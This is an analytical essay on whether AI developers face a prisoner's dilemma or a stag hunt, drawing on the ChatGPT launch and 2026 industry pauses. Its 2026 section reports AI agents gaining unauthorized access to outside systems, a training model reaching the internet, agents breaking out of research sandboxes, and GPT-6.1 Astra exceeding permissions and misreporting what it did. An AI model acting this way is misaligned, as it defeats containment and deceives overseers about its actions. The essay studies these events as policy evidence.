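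Cunningham and colleagues work out what a self-sustaining acceleration would require. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, so halving the computing power doubles the efficiency. They then consider the percentage by which the pace of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent, with staff and computing power held fixed. This percentage is the sum of two effects. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is usually well below 1 because the easy ideas come first. The second comes through AI, as greater efficiency produces a more capable model, which then helps with the research. Progress speeds up by itself only if the sum exceeds 1.

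The same condition determines whether a lead shrinks or grows. Suppose two companies have equal staff and chips and don't copy each other, but one's algorithms are 50 percent more efficient. If E is 0.8, the leader's efficiency grows about 8 percent more slowly than its rival's, because the leader has already used up more of the easy ideas, and the gap shrinks. If E is 1.2, the leader's efficiency grows about 8 percent faster, and the gap widens.

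Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the acceleration of AI progress would sustain itself only if each additional point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has added 9 percent since the arrival of coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own). At 14 points a year, that would multiply research productivity by about 3.3 in a year, whereas self-sustaining acceleration would need a factor of about 7.

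The estimate could be well off, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising. They also list factors that could limit it, such as too few chips for experiments, too little good data, and parts of research that still need human judgment. Their result makes it unlikely that the current leader is already pulling away from its rivals, but they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

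A lead could also compound through money, even if E stays below 1, because a company that earns more can buy more chips than its rivals. The comparison above leaves this out by assuming that both companies have the same number of chips. The record on this is also mixed so far. OpenAI had more revenue and far more users than Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic still overtook it on the index in 2026.

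Companies' beliefs about whether a lead compounds may affect their conduct more than whether it actually does. A developer that expects the next year or two to decide the race permanently will put a very high value on T, the payoff from racing alone, and will see holding back alone as ruinous. If the estimate is right, the permanent lead that developer is racing for is not yet attainable.

### What short leads do to the payoffs

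Short leads reduce A − B, the advantage of coming first rather than second, for any one release. In the earlier example this advantage was 60, so racing alone brought a gain of 12 against 5 in added danger. If rivals erase most of the advantage within weeks and it falls below 25, the gain drops below 5 and the dilemma becomes a stag hunt, provided the danger stays the same. But a single release probably carries only a small part of the total danger, so the gain and the added danger may shrink together and leave the game a prisoner's dilemma.

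Premise 2 depends mainly on how long a company holds back alone. A company could probably withstand a pause of a few weeks. Anthropic grew quickly while it was several points behind, OpenAI regained the top score within a month of losing it to Gemini 3, and customers who left could easily return. A pause of four to seven months would do more harm, because by the end of it the best open-weight models would have caught up with the company's most advanced product. The company would then be charging for a product no better than one that customers could download for free, while still paying for chips.

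The speed of open-weight developers also makes a joint pause less valuable to the closed companies. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI stopped but open-weight developers did not, the three would lose their advantage over free models within months. The payoff from mutual restraint, R, is therefore attractive to them only if the agreement also covers the developers just behind the frontier, or if those developers depend so heavily on copying the leaders that they would slow down too.

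The data support premise 2 fairly well for long pauses but only weakly for short ones. They provide much less evidence about premise 1, because every figure here comes from a market in which the rivals were racing. Such figures can show what a company loses by falling behind, but not what it would gain by racing while the others held back.

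## The ChatGPT launch and the end of restraint at Google and Anthropic, 2022–2023

The most often cited example of the dilemma began in the autumn of 2022, when Google and Anthropic each had a chatbot they had chosen not to release. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, and by the end of March 2023 all three companies had a chatbot on the market. Unlike later market data, the episode could therefore provide evidence of what a developer does, and what it gains, when its rivals aren't yet racing.

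### Two unreleased chatbots

At a company meeting in early December 2022, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity by keeping its chatbot technology, LaMDA, in-house. According to a CNBC report republished by Newsio (2022), chief executive Sundar Pichai and head of AI Jeff Dean replied that Google had similar capabilities to OpenAI but more to lose from mistakes, because people had to be able to trust its answers. Dean said that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small startup. For search, he worried most about false answers, and for other uses about bias, toxicity and safety.

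Dean and Pichai had a reason to make their decision sound principled, because ChatGPT had just made it look bad for business. James Manyika, another senior Google executive, gave an outside audience a similar message that month. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) quotes him on the technology's "extraordinary range of risks and challenges".

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. It also wrote that it generally didn't publish its work on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities.

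*Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, reports that Anthropic decided in the summer of 2022 to delay releasing its model because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), Amodei added that the company hadn't been sure of the model's safety properties. He put the delay at roughly six months.

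These explanations also date from after ChatGPT's success. But Anthropic's restraint is harder to explain as self-interest than Google's, because Anthropic had no existing business for a chatbot to damage. It was a startup of about 50 people that badly needed money and attention, and a successful release would have brought both.

### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI's staff expected little from ChatGPT. The company announced it with a blog post and a single tweet, and the team called it a "low-key research preview". Liam Fedus, a scientist at OpenAI, recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) that ChatGPT couldn't even do arithmetic. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that the company saw it as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology. OpenAI hoped public feedback would help it fix some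 of the flaws.

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a report in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023), but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't know it had launched. By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). That month Microsoft announced a new $10 billion deal with OpenAI, which it had backed since 2019.

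The payoff from moving first turned out to be enormous, but premise 1 (T > R) is about what a developer expects when it chooses. People who expected at most 100,000 users probably didn't release ChatGPT to win the market, and they can hardly have expected Google to rewrite its product plans in response.

OpenAI may not have thought it was moving first. According to a June 2026 Reuters story, printed in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman immediately ordered staff to fast-track a competing product. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. Briefly's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT and doubled in size. The result was pure chaos* summarizes a similar account, in which rumors about Anthropic led OpenAI to rush out GPT-3.5 with a new chat interface.

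If this is right, OpenAI was comparing P with S because it thought a rival was about to release. By Amodei's account, it was wrong about the rival, since Anthropic had built a chatbot but decided to keep it private. Mutual restraint in a stag hunt can break down this way, because a rumor can make a developer too unsure of its rival to keep holding back.

A public promise by Anthropic not to release first might have reassured OpenAI if the two were in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, the promise would have made no difference, because OpenAI would have wanted to release anyway. Anthropic made no such promise, so the launch doesn't show which game OpenAI was in. The Reuters account also relies on unnamed sources. OpenAI's wish for public feedback may have been reason enough to release a model it already had.

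### Google's "code red" and Bard

Google changed course within weeks. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that shortly before Christmas 2022, Pichai decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, had to persuade the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives due to discuss the safety of Google's products, to drop their usual caution.

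Press reports called this mobilization a "code red". The US Department of Justice, which was suing Google over its dominance in search, later tied the code red to Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans to add ChatGPT to its search engine, Bing. But according to The New York Times, Pichai gave his order before Microsoft announced the deal, so ChatGPT's popularity alone seems to have been enough to alarm Google. By the end of January, Google had told one of its AI teams in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", according to the Associated Press (O'Brien, 2023).

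On February 6, 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. It opened Bard to "trusted testers" first and promised a public release "in the coming weeks", according to TechCentral. The next day Microsoft presented a new version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that he hoped Google would respond, adding, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Google then had about 93 percent of the search market and Bing slightly over 3 percent (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*). Microsoft therefore had much to gain and little to lose from disrupting the market.

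That same week, Bard made a factual error in a promotional video, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost more than $100 billion in market value, roughly 8 percent of its value in December. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reports that when employees questioned the plans for Bard in early March, the head of Bard reassured them that it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search". Google released Bard to the public that month.

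Google hadn't solved the problem it had given as a reason for waiting. In an interview reported by Murray (2023) in April, Pichai said nobody in the field had yet stopped language models from making things up. The main change since November was in what Google's rivals were doing.

Google remained cautious with the search engine that people relied on, even after it released a separate chatbot. In October 2023 it still offered AI-generated search answers only in the United States, India and Japan, and only to people who opted in.

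### How Anthropic explained its change of course

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the same month as Bard and GPT-4. In *Core views on AI safety*, published on March 8, the company wrote that it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between it and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

This is an argument about marginal risk. In mid-2022, a public Claude would have shown every competitor what was possible and might have set off a race. By March 2023, ChatGPT had already done so, and releasing Claude would add much less risk. According to NDTV, Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic could release its model once someone else had started the arms race, and that "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay.

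Claude's release may well have added only a little pressure. But if every company is willing to release any model close in capability to the best one already public, the least cautious company decides when all of them stop holding back. Each later release looks almost harmless by itself, although together they make up the race that Anthropic had wanted to avoid.

### Mapping the case onto the payoffs

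The next table treats a public release as racing and keeping a chatbot private as restraint.

| Period | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 30, 2022 | R | R | R |
| December 2022 to early 2023 | T | S | S |
| From March 2023 | P | P | P |

Amodei compared his 2022 decision to the prisoner's dilemma. Perrigo reports that Amodei believes the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that act responsibly. "I don't want us to be in this impossible prisoner's dilemma," Amodei said.

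Anthropic and Google both held back their chatbots while their rivals did, and released them after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If racing had been their dominant strategy, they would have released them in 2022 without waiting for a rival. In a stag hunt, the best reply is to match a rival in this way.

Their conduct is still consistent with a prisoner's dilemma. Players who expect to meet again may hold back until someone defects, as in the grim trigger strategy. But the companies may also have changed their estimates of the payoffs. Before ChatGPT, nobody knew how many people wanted a chatbot, so T may have looked small to everyone. Afterwards the demand was obvious, and a company might have released its chatbot to meet it, regardless of what its rivals did. The companies learned about the demand from the rival's release itself, so the case doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

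The same uncertainty makes Anthropic's delay weaker evidence that the company preferred mutual restraint to racing alone (R > T). Perrigo writes that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but Amodei couldn't have known that in the summer of 2022. If he expected about as little from a chatbot as OpenAI's staff did, he thought he was giving up much less than that.

**Premise 2 (P > S).** Releasing was probably each company's best reply to ChatGPT. If Anthropic had stayed out of the market, it would have had to ask investors to fund increasingly expensive models without a product. By mid-2024 it had raised more than $7 billion, much of which would have been hard to get without a product.

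The evidence is more mixed for Google. Alphabet's $100 billion fall in value, sometimes cited as the cost of waiting, followed a hurried announcement that contained a mistake. Investors were probably worried about Google's position as well as the mistake. Dan Ives, an analyst quoted by Bove, wrote that Wall Street was now worried about Google's AI efforts and its search business. Still, a few more weeks of checking might have spared Google the loss, so its best reply may have been to release, but less hastily.

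The loss of search users that Google feared didn't happen in the first year. In October, Fortune (2023) wrote that Bing was still "a bit player" in search despite its new chatbot. Nadella later described his challenge to Google as "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). By then Google had its own chatbot, so nobody knows how many users it would have lost without one.

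**Premise 3 (R > P).** In financial terms, this premise is probably false for OpenAI. If all three companies had kept their chatbots private, OpenAI would have remained a little-known research company. Instead, in June 2026 it was planning to go public at a valuation of around $1 trillion, according to a Reuters story carried by Inside Retail. OpenAI would have to weigh the added danger very heavily to prefer the world of early 2022. Google, by contrast, had a profitable search business that a chatbot race could only threaten. OpenAI may therefore have been in a deadlock, with much less reason to hold back, while Google was in a stag hunt, content to hold back as long as everyone else did.

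Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that products were appearing before anyone fully understood how they behaved. This common criticism is a weaker claim than the prisoner's dilemma. Google's order to its review council supports it, since the order shows that competition reduced caution at one company. But the order doesn't show that Google would have hurried without ChatGPT, which the dilemma would require.

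### Other explanations for Google's caution

In 2023 Google and the US government argued in court about why the company had waited to release its chatbot technology. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that releasing it was "not quite yet responsible" because of false and toxic answers. Google was "gradually developing it" out of sight. The Department of Justice argued that Google had been far ahead and had held back for fear of losing its search monopoly. As evidence, it pointed to how quickly Google produced a chatbot once Microsoft became a threat.

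Both sides had an interest in their account of the delay. The government needed to show that Google's dominance had harmed consumers, and delaying a useful technology would count as harm, while Google needed an innocent explanation. Alba and Nylen also note that Raghavan's modest description of Google's AI contradicted what the company told its investors.

The government's theory gives Google the payoffs of a stag hunt. Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it shown next to search results. A Google chatbot with no competitors would have drawn people away from those ads, making T lower than R. Once another company's chatbot threatened to do the same, holding back no longer protected Google's income. Google would have released Bard when it did even if nobody at the company cared about the dangers of AI.

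Reputation could have had the same effect. A false answer does more damage to Google than to a startup, and the reaction to Bard's first public mistake suggests that Dean was right to worry. But ChatGPT also got the public used to chatbots that make mistakes. Altman tweeted in December 2022 that it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT "for anything important right now". Google may have found it easier to release an unreliable product after a competitor had become famous by releasing one.

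Cost is a less convincing explanation. Writing an answer with a language model takes more computing power than returning a list of search links, and at Google's scale the difference would be expensive. But Google could have limited the cost by offering a chatbot to a small group, as it later did with Bard. In CNBC's account of the December meeting, Dean and Pichai discuss the consequences of mistakes, not the cost of running the model.

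The technology may also have been too weak to be worth selling. The novelist Robin Sloan, who tested a Google writing assistant before ChatGPT came out, told O'Brien it was of little use to him. Dean said the technology wasn't ready for a broad release. But OpenAI released ChatGPT even though it was unreliable too, so poor quality can explain Google's delay only if Google had higher standards than OpenAI. Google's reputation and its search business would both have given it a reason to have higher standards.

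All these explanations would make racing alone less attractive to Google even if it had no concern about a shared catastrophe. Most of them don't apply to Anthropic, which had no established product and little reputation to protect, so its delay is better evidence than Google's that fear of a race can hold a developer back.

### Whether waiting did lasting harm

Google recovered, and when its Gemini 3 took the lead in November 2025, OpenAI declared a "code red". The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI's Sam Altman declares 'code red' to improve ChatGPT* calls this an "ironic twist", since Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier. By then the lead had changed hands so often that Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* compared the race to musical chairs. But Google hasn't won back everything it might have had, since many of ChatGPT's users might have started with a Google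 chatbot if one had come out first.

Anthropic's loss among ordinary users was larger. Amodei said in February 2026 that the delay was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that". Claude still had only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users at the end of 2025. Some of that gap would probably exist even without the delay, because Anthropic had 50 people and little computing power and might have struggled to serve 100 million users in two months, while OpenAI had Microsoft's help. Amodei also has a reason to stress the loss, since a sacrifice for safety improves Anthropic's reputation.

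Anthropic did better with businesses. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (January 2026) called its system the most powerful and popular one for global business. By May, investors valued Anthropic at nearly what OpenAI hoped to be worth when it went public. Anthropic's reputation for caution, which came partly from the 2022 delay, may have helped. Perrigo found that many people concerned with AI safety saw the delay as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money.

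The harm to both companies was therefore real but limited, and neither took as large a risk as premise 2 describes. Each went less than four months without a public chatbot after ChatGPT appeared, and both kept developing their models in private, so they had something to sell when they decided to release. A developer that had also stopped training new models would have had much more to catch up on.

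Amodei hasn't claimed that the delay achieved much. In 2024 he told Perrigo, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it was "not totally clear-cut".

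## What developers did under competition, 2024–2026

By 2024 every frontier developer had several rivals that were clearly racing, so a company that held back was largely alone. If racing is a dominant strategy, no company should have accepted a real loss of position by holding back. The record since then is therefore a test of premise 2 (P > S), but not of premise 1, because the rivals never all held back at once.

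### Shorter tests and late safety documents

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers of OpenAI's newest models had days, compared with up to six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is probably true, but automation mostly speeds up the search for problems somebody has already thought of, and a former tester told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

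Developers also published safety documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published the model card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks. Google called the release experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without such a document, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

GPT-4's long testing period began before the release of ChatGPT, so the Financial Times was in effect comparing OpenAI before and after the race began. The comparison supports the claim that competition lowers safety, but not the stronger claim that OpenAI would have cut its testing whatever its rivals did, because by 2025 its rivals were all racing too.

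### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The companies' written policies are more informative, because they set out what a developer would do in different circumstances. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level requires. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause covering what happens if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements in response, but it must first confirm that the danger has really changed and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

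OpenAI's reasoning is about marginal risk: its safeguards prevent less harm once a rival's unguarded model is available, because anyone who wants dangerous help can get it there. A company that reasons this way relaxes its safeguards because a rival has, as a player would in a stag hunt. If racing were the dominant strategy, OpenAI would have no reason to wait for the rival. The condition about stronger safeguards also limits how far they can weaken. If two companies both had this clause, neither could use the other's small adjustment to justify going lower still, but a third company without any such policy could lead both to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level.

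Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to make them safe, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. A report from June, summarized by Fudan University, similarly argues that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer, so a pause should cover the well-resourced laboratories of several countries and be verifiable.

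This nearly adopts premise 2 as company policy, with an exception for a developer that is far ahead. The exception makes sense because a company with a six-month lead can stop for three months and still be first. The leader in the 2013 Oxford model also takes more precautions when its lead is larger.

But a company can withdraw a promise and still do what it had promised. Later in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic held back more than their rivals' behavior required.

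### The pauses and delays of 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems, and such incidents led to several of the year's pauses. A model gets its basic abilities from pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for completing tasks in practice environments.

| Developer | What it held back | When | Stated reason | What continued |
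|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos | February to June | The model's hacking ability | Internal use, and access for selected partners |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced August 18; the largest planned run waited until August 28 | The incidents, and Astra's hacking ability | Smaller training runs |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments, and outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Several weeks, disclosed August 31 | The incidents | Lower-risk training |
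| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | A model in training reached the internet | Work with less capable models |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, shelved in September | The model overstepped its instructions | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | A higher standard of safety | Smaller-scale research, and new releases |

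The longest of these delays came before the summer's incidents. In April Anthropic said it wouldn't release Mythos to the public because of the model's hacking ability, and at about the same time it moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the product teams stopped developing most new features, and that for about a month nobody could change the environments used for reinforcement learning. During that freeze the company found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April and held the top score on Epoch AI's index until June.

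OpenAI's restraint began in July, when it restricted its research systems immediately after its own incident. In August it also slowed work on Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. On August 7 the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios reports that the framework then required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. By September 1, OpenAI had confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level, and described how it would release the model anyway, with its strongest hacking abilities at first available only to a small group of testers. OpenAI could have invoked the 2025 clause on careless rivals, but the statement doesn't mention it.

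The two-week pause in training was partial from the start. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), right after the July incident the company stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools inside its research computers, then let each type of work resume as it met new security rules. Anthropic also ended its pause in stages. By August 31 it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

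OpenAI's second pause covered more and lasted 11 days. Before restarting, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on October 1. OpenAI also barred internet access during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into the pause.

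GPT-6.1 Astra was a different case, because OpenAI had finished the model and put it on the product schedule. In tests, it went beyond what it had permission to do and sometimes misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions.

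Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. His claim deserves less weight than a delay with specific dates, because the statement was brief and he has a stake in the matter.

The last delay in the table is the hardest to reconcile with a dominant strategy, because no incident forced it. In November Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Amodei conceded in his notes that smaller-scale research was continuing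 and would recover some but not all of the lost time.

### How much the delays cost

Most of these delays were short relative to the industry's pace. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, so a developer that made no progress would fall about half a point behind in two weeks and 1.6 points behind in six. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped completely, so their actual losses were probably smaller, and both have recovered from larger deficits.

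Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). His claim has some support, since a model typically holds the top score for only about seven weeks. But METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data that autumn and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a company that lost six weeks in a year would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as in the year before.

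Investors showed no sign of alarm. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on November 30, the day Amodei published his essay, though this is weak evidence that investors liked the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, notes that the index provider MSCI added the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them. The prospectus had also disclosed in October that Anthropic was putting off pretraining for more than a month.

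The expected effect would have been hard to see in any case. On the same assumptions that put the cost of a six-month delay at about 5 percent of Anthropic's value, a six-week delay would cost about 1.1 percent, or around $16 billion. The value of its shares can change by far more than that in a day. Lost customers would add to the cost, but customers couldn't react to a model that didn't exist yet, and they could still buy everything Anthropic already sold. Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9.

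Anthropic withheld Mythos for four months, a period in which the frontier would normally advance by nearly 5 points. Anthropic's best public model was 4 points behind OpenAI's in May, so an earlier general release of Mythos might have closed much of that gap or put Anthropic in front. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches.

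He has a reason to stress the sacrifice, and the revenue figures don't show much of one. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026, and most of that growth came while the company was keeping its best model from the public. Nobody knows how much more it would have earned by releasing the model. The case therefore shows that a developer will give up some of its technical lead while its business is growing fast, but it is weaker evidence of what a company that is losing customers would do.

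OpenAI's new monitoring continues to use computing power after training resumes. OpenAI estimates the amount at about 20 percent of what the monitored models use, though this varies with the kind of work. A less careful rival could use that computing power to build a better model. Whether OpenAI keeps the monitoring once a rival takes the lead will be a better test of premise 2 than the 11-day pause.

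### Whether rivals matched the pauses

A developer might pause in the hope that its rivals will do the same. If the 2026 pauses were conditional cooperation of this kind, one company's pause should have led others to pause, and a company whose rivals did not follow should have resumed development at full speed.

OpenAI announced its pause on August 18, and two weeks later Anthropic became the second leading laboratory to reveal one (Nolan, 2026). Although the disclosures came close together, Anthropic had paused in response to its own incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company needed time to install monitors and strengthen its test systems. Anthropic also doesn't seem to have been trying to encourage its rivals to stop. On August 14, when it had probably already stopped some of this training, it said publicly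 that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The companies also told each other about pauses and restarts too late. OpenAI's two-week pause was apparently over when the company announced it. The September pause began on the 20th, but OpenAI first disclosed the incident behind it on the 25th, so Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5 on the 22nd was not a decision to exploit a rival's restraint. OpenAI then restarted on October 1 but did not say so until October 23. For those three weeks, a rival holding back because it thought OpenAI was too would have been mistaken. This gap arose even though the companies weren't trying to hide anything, and Fudenberg and Koh's models of hidden progress suggest how damaging such a gap can be.

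Anthropic's November delay gave its rivals more information to act on, since they knew in advance when it was supposed to end. The only prompt reply from a competitor came within hours, when Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, issued a statement proposing limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities. They set no threshold or date and announced no matching delay in training, though Anthropic had not made its own delay conditional on one. The four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace in September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), but none of the pauses that followed was made in exchange for another.

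Anthropic distinguishes between two kinds of "pacing". Within a company, it means putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Across the industry, it means a lawful way to coordinate that others can verify. Anthropic describes its actions up to August as the first kind.

### How far self-interest explains them

The pauses may simply have been in the companies' own interest. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any of them might sue, complain to a regulator or take their business elsewhere. An agent that can escape from a test environment can also damage its developer's own systems, so the developer benefits from stopping to repair the environment.

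Better security also protects a developer's lead from theft, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to secure its computers before training its next model. Customers also don't want to buy an agent that ignores its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may illustrate a 2019 argument by Askell and colleagues that customers limit how far competition can lower safety.

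Reputation works more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in those practices. If he is right, visible caution attracts researchers and may later improve rivals' conduct. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", though he also writes that the race to the bottom is "very real".

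Tech Trenches interprets the same facts less favorably. Anthropic has tended to issue warnings close to a product launch or a financing event, and the November essay came 11 days after a listing that raised $81 billion. Tech Trenches admits that this doesn't prove anyone planned the timing. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports other critics' argument that a slowdown among the largest companies would strengthen their position while others are trying to catch up. This may explain why a leader would want rules that bind everyone, but not why it would stop its own training while smaller companies continue, since that helps them catch up.

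Outsiders also have to take the length of the November delay largely on trust. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. But even this critic believes something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

If a developer pauses out of self-interest, the dominance claim is false in that case, because the payoffs in a game cover everything the players care about, including lawsuits and stolen weights. No regulator had to make OpenAI pause for 11 days. If it was better off pausing than training on insecure systems while its rivals raced, then racing wasn't its best choice at the time, and premise 2 failed for that decision.

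The explanation does affect how far this restraint is likely to go. A company that pauses to protect itself will resume once it is safe from lawsuits and theft, even if other people are still in danger. Most of the risks behind the 2026 pauses were ones that would affect a company quickly, since a break-in has an identifiable victim and often an identifiable culprit. The pauses are therefore poor evidence that a company would stop solely because of a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe some years away, which has no identifiable victim or culprit.

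### Telling the explanations apart

Anthropic's pledge to extend its delay beyond January if necessary provides a possible test of whether it would hold back under competitive pressure. A rival might release a much stronger model in December. If Anthropic still refuses to start training until it has met its own standard, and loses customers as a result, it didn't delay merely because it had little to lose. If it starts on schedule with the work unfinished, it did so because of competition. Outsiders could tell which happened only if they knew what the standard was before the rival's release. Independent evaluators inside the company could record it, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

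Distinguishing self-interest from concern about shared risk would take a different kind of case, such as a developer withholding a profitable model that endangers only people who could never trace the harm to the developer. Mythos comes closest so far, because criminals would have used it to attack other people's systems, though the publicity would probably have hurt Anthropic. A pause with public terms that ended early because rivals failed to match it would be evidence of conditional cooperation, but no pause so far has ended that way.

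Racing is better treated as several decisions with different payoffs, including when to train, whom to sell to and how much computing power to spend on safety. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.1 Astra was worth holding back in the same weeks that it was working to resume training. The 2026 record fits the view that racing isn't the dominant strategy for some releases and for short interruptions of training. It doesn't establish whether racing is dominant for the choice that matters most to the dilemma argument, which is whether to stay at the frontier at all.

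A company that withholds a model can still use it to write code and help build the next one, and can put it on sale within days if a competitor gets too close. A company that stops training has no such model in reserve. It would still have to pay for chips it had promised to rent, and after a year it would be around 14 points behind on Epoch AI's index. Mistral has fallen further behind than that and has not recovered.

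Neither company has come near that choice. Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely.

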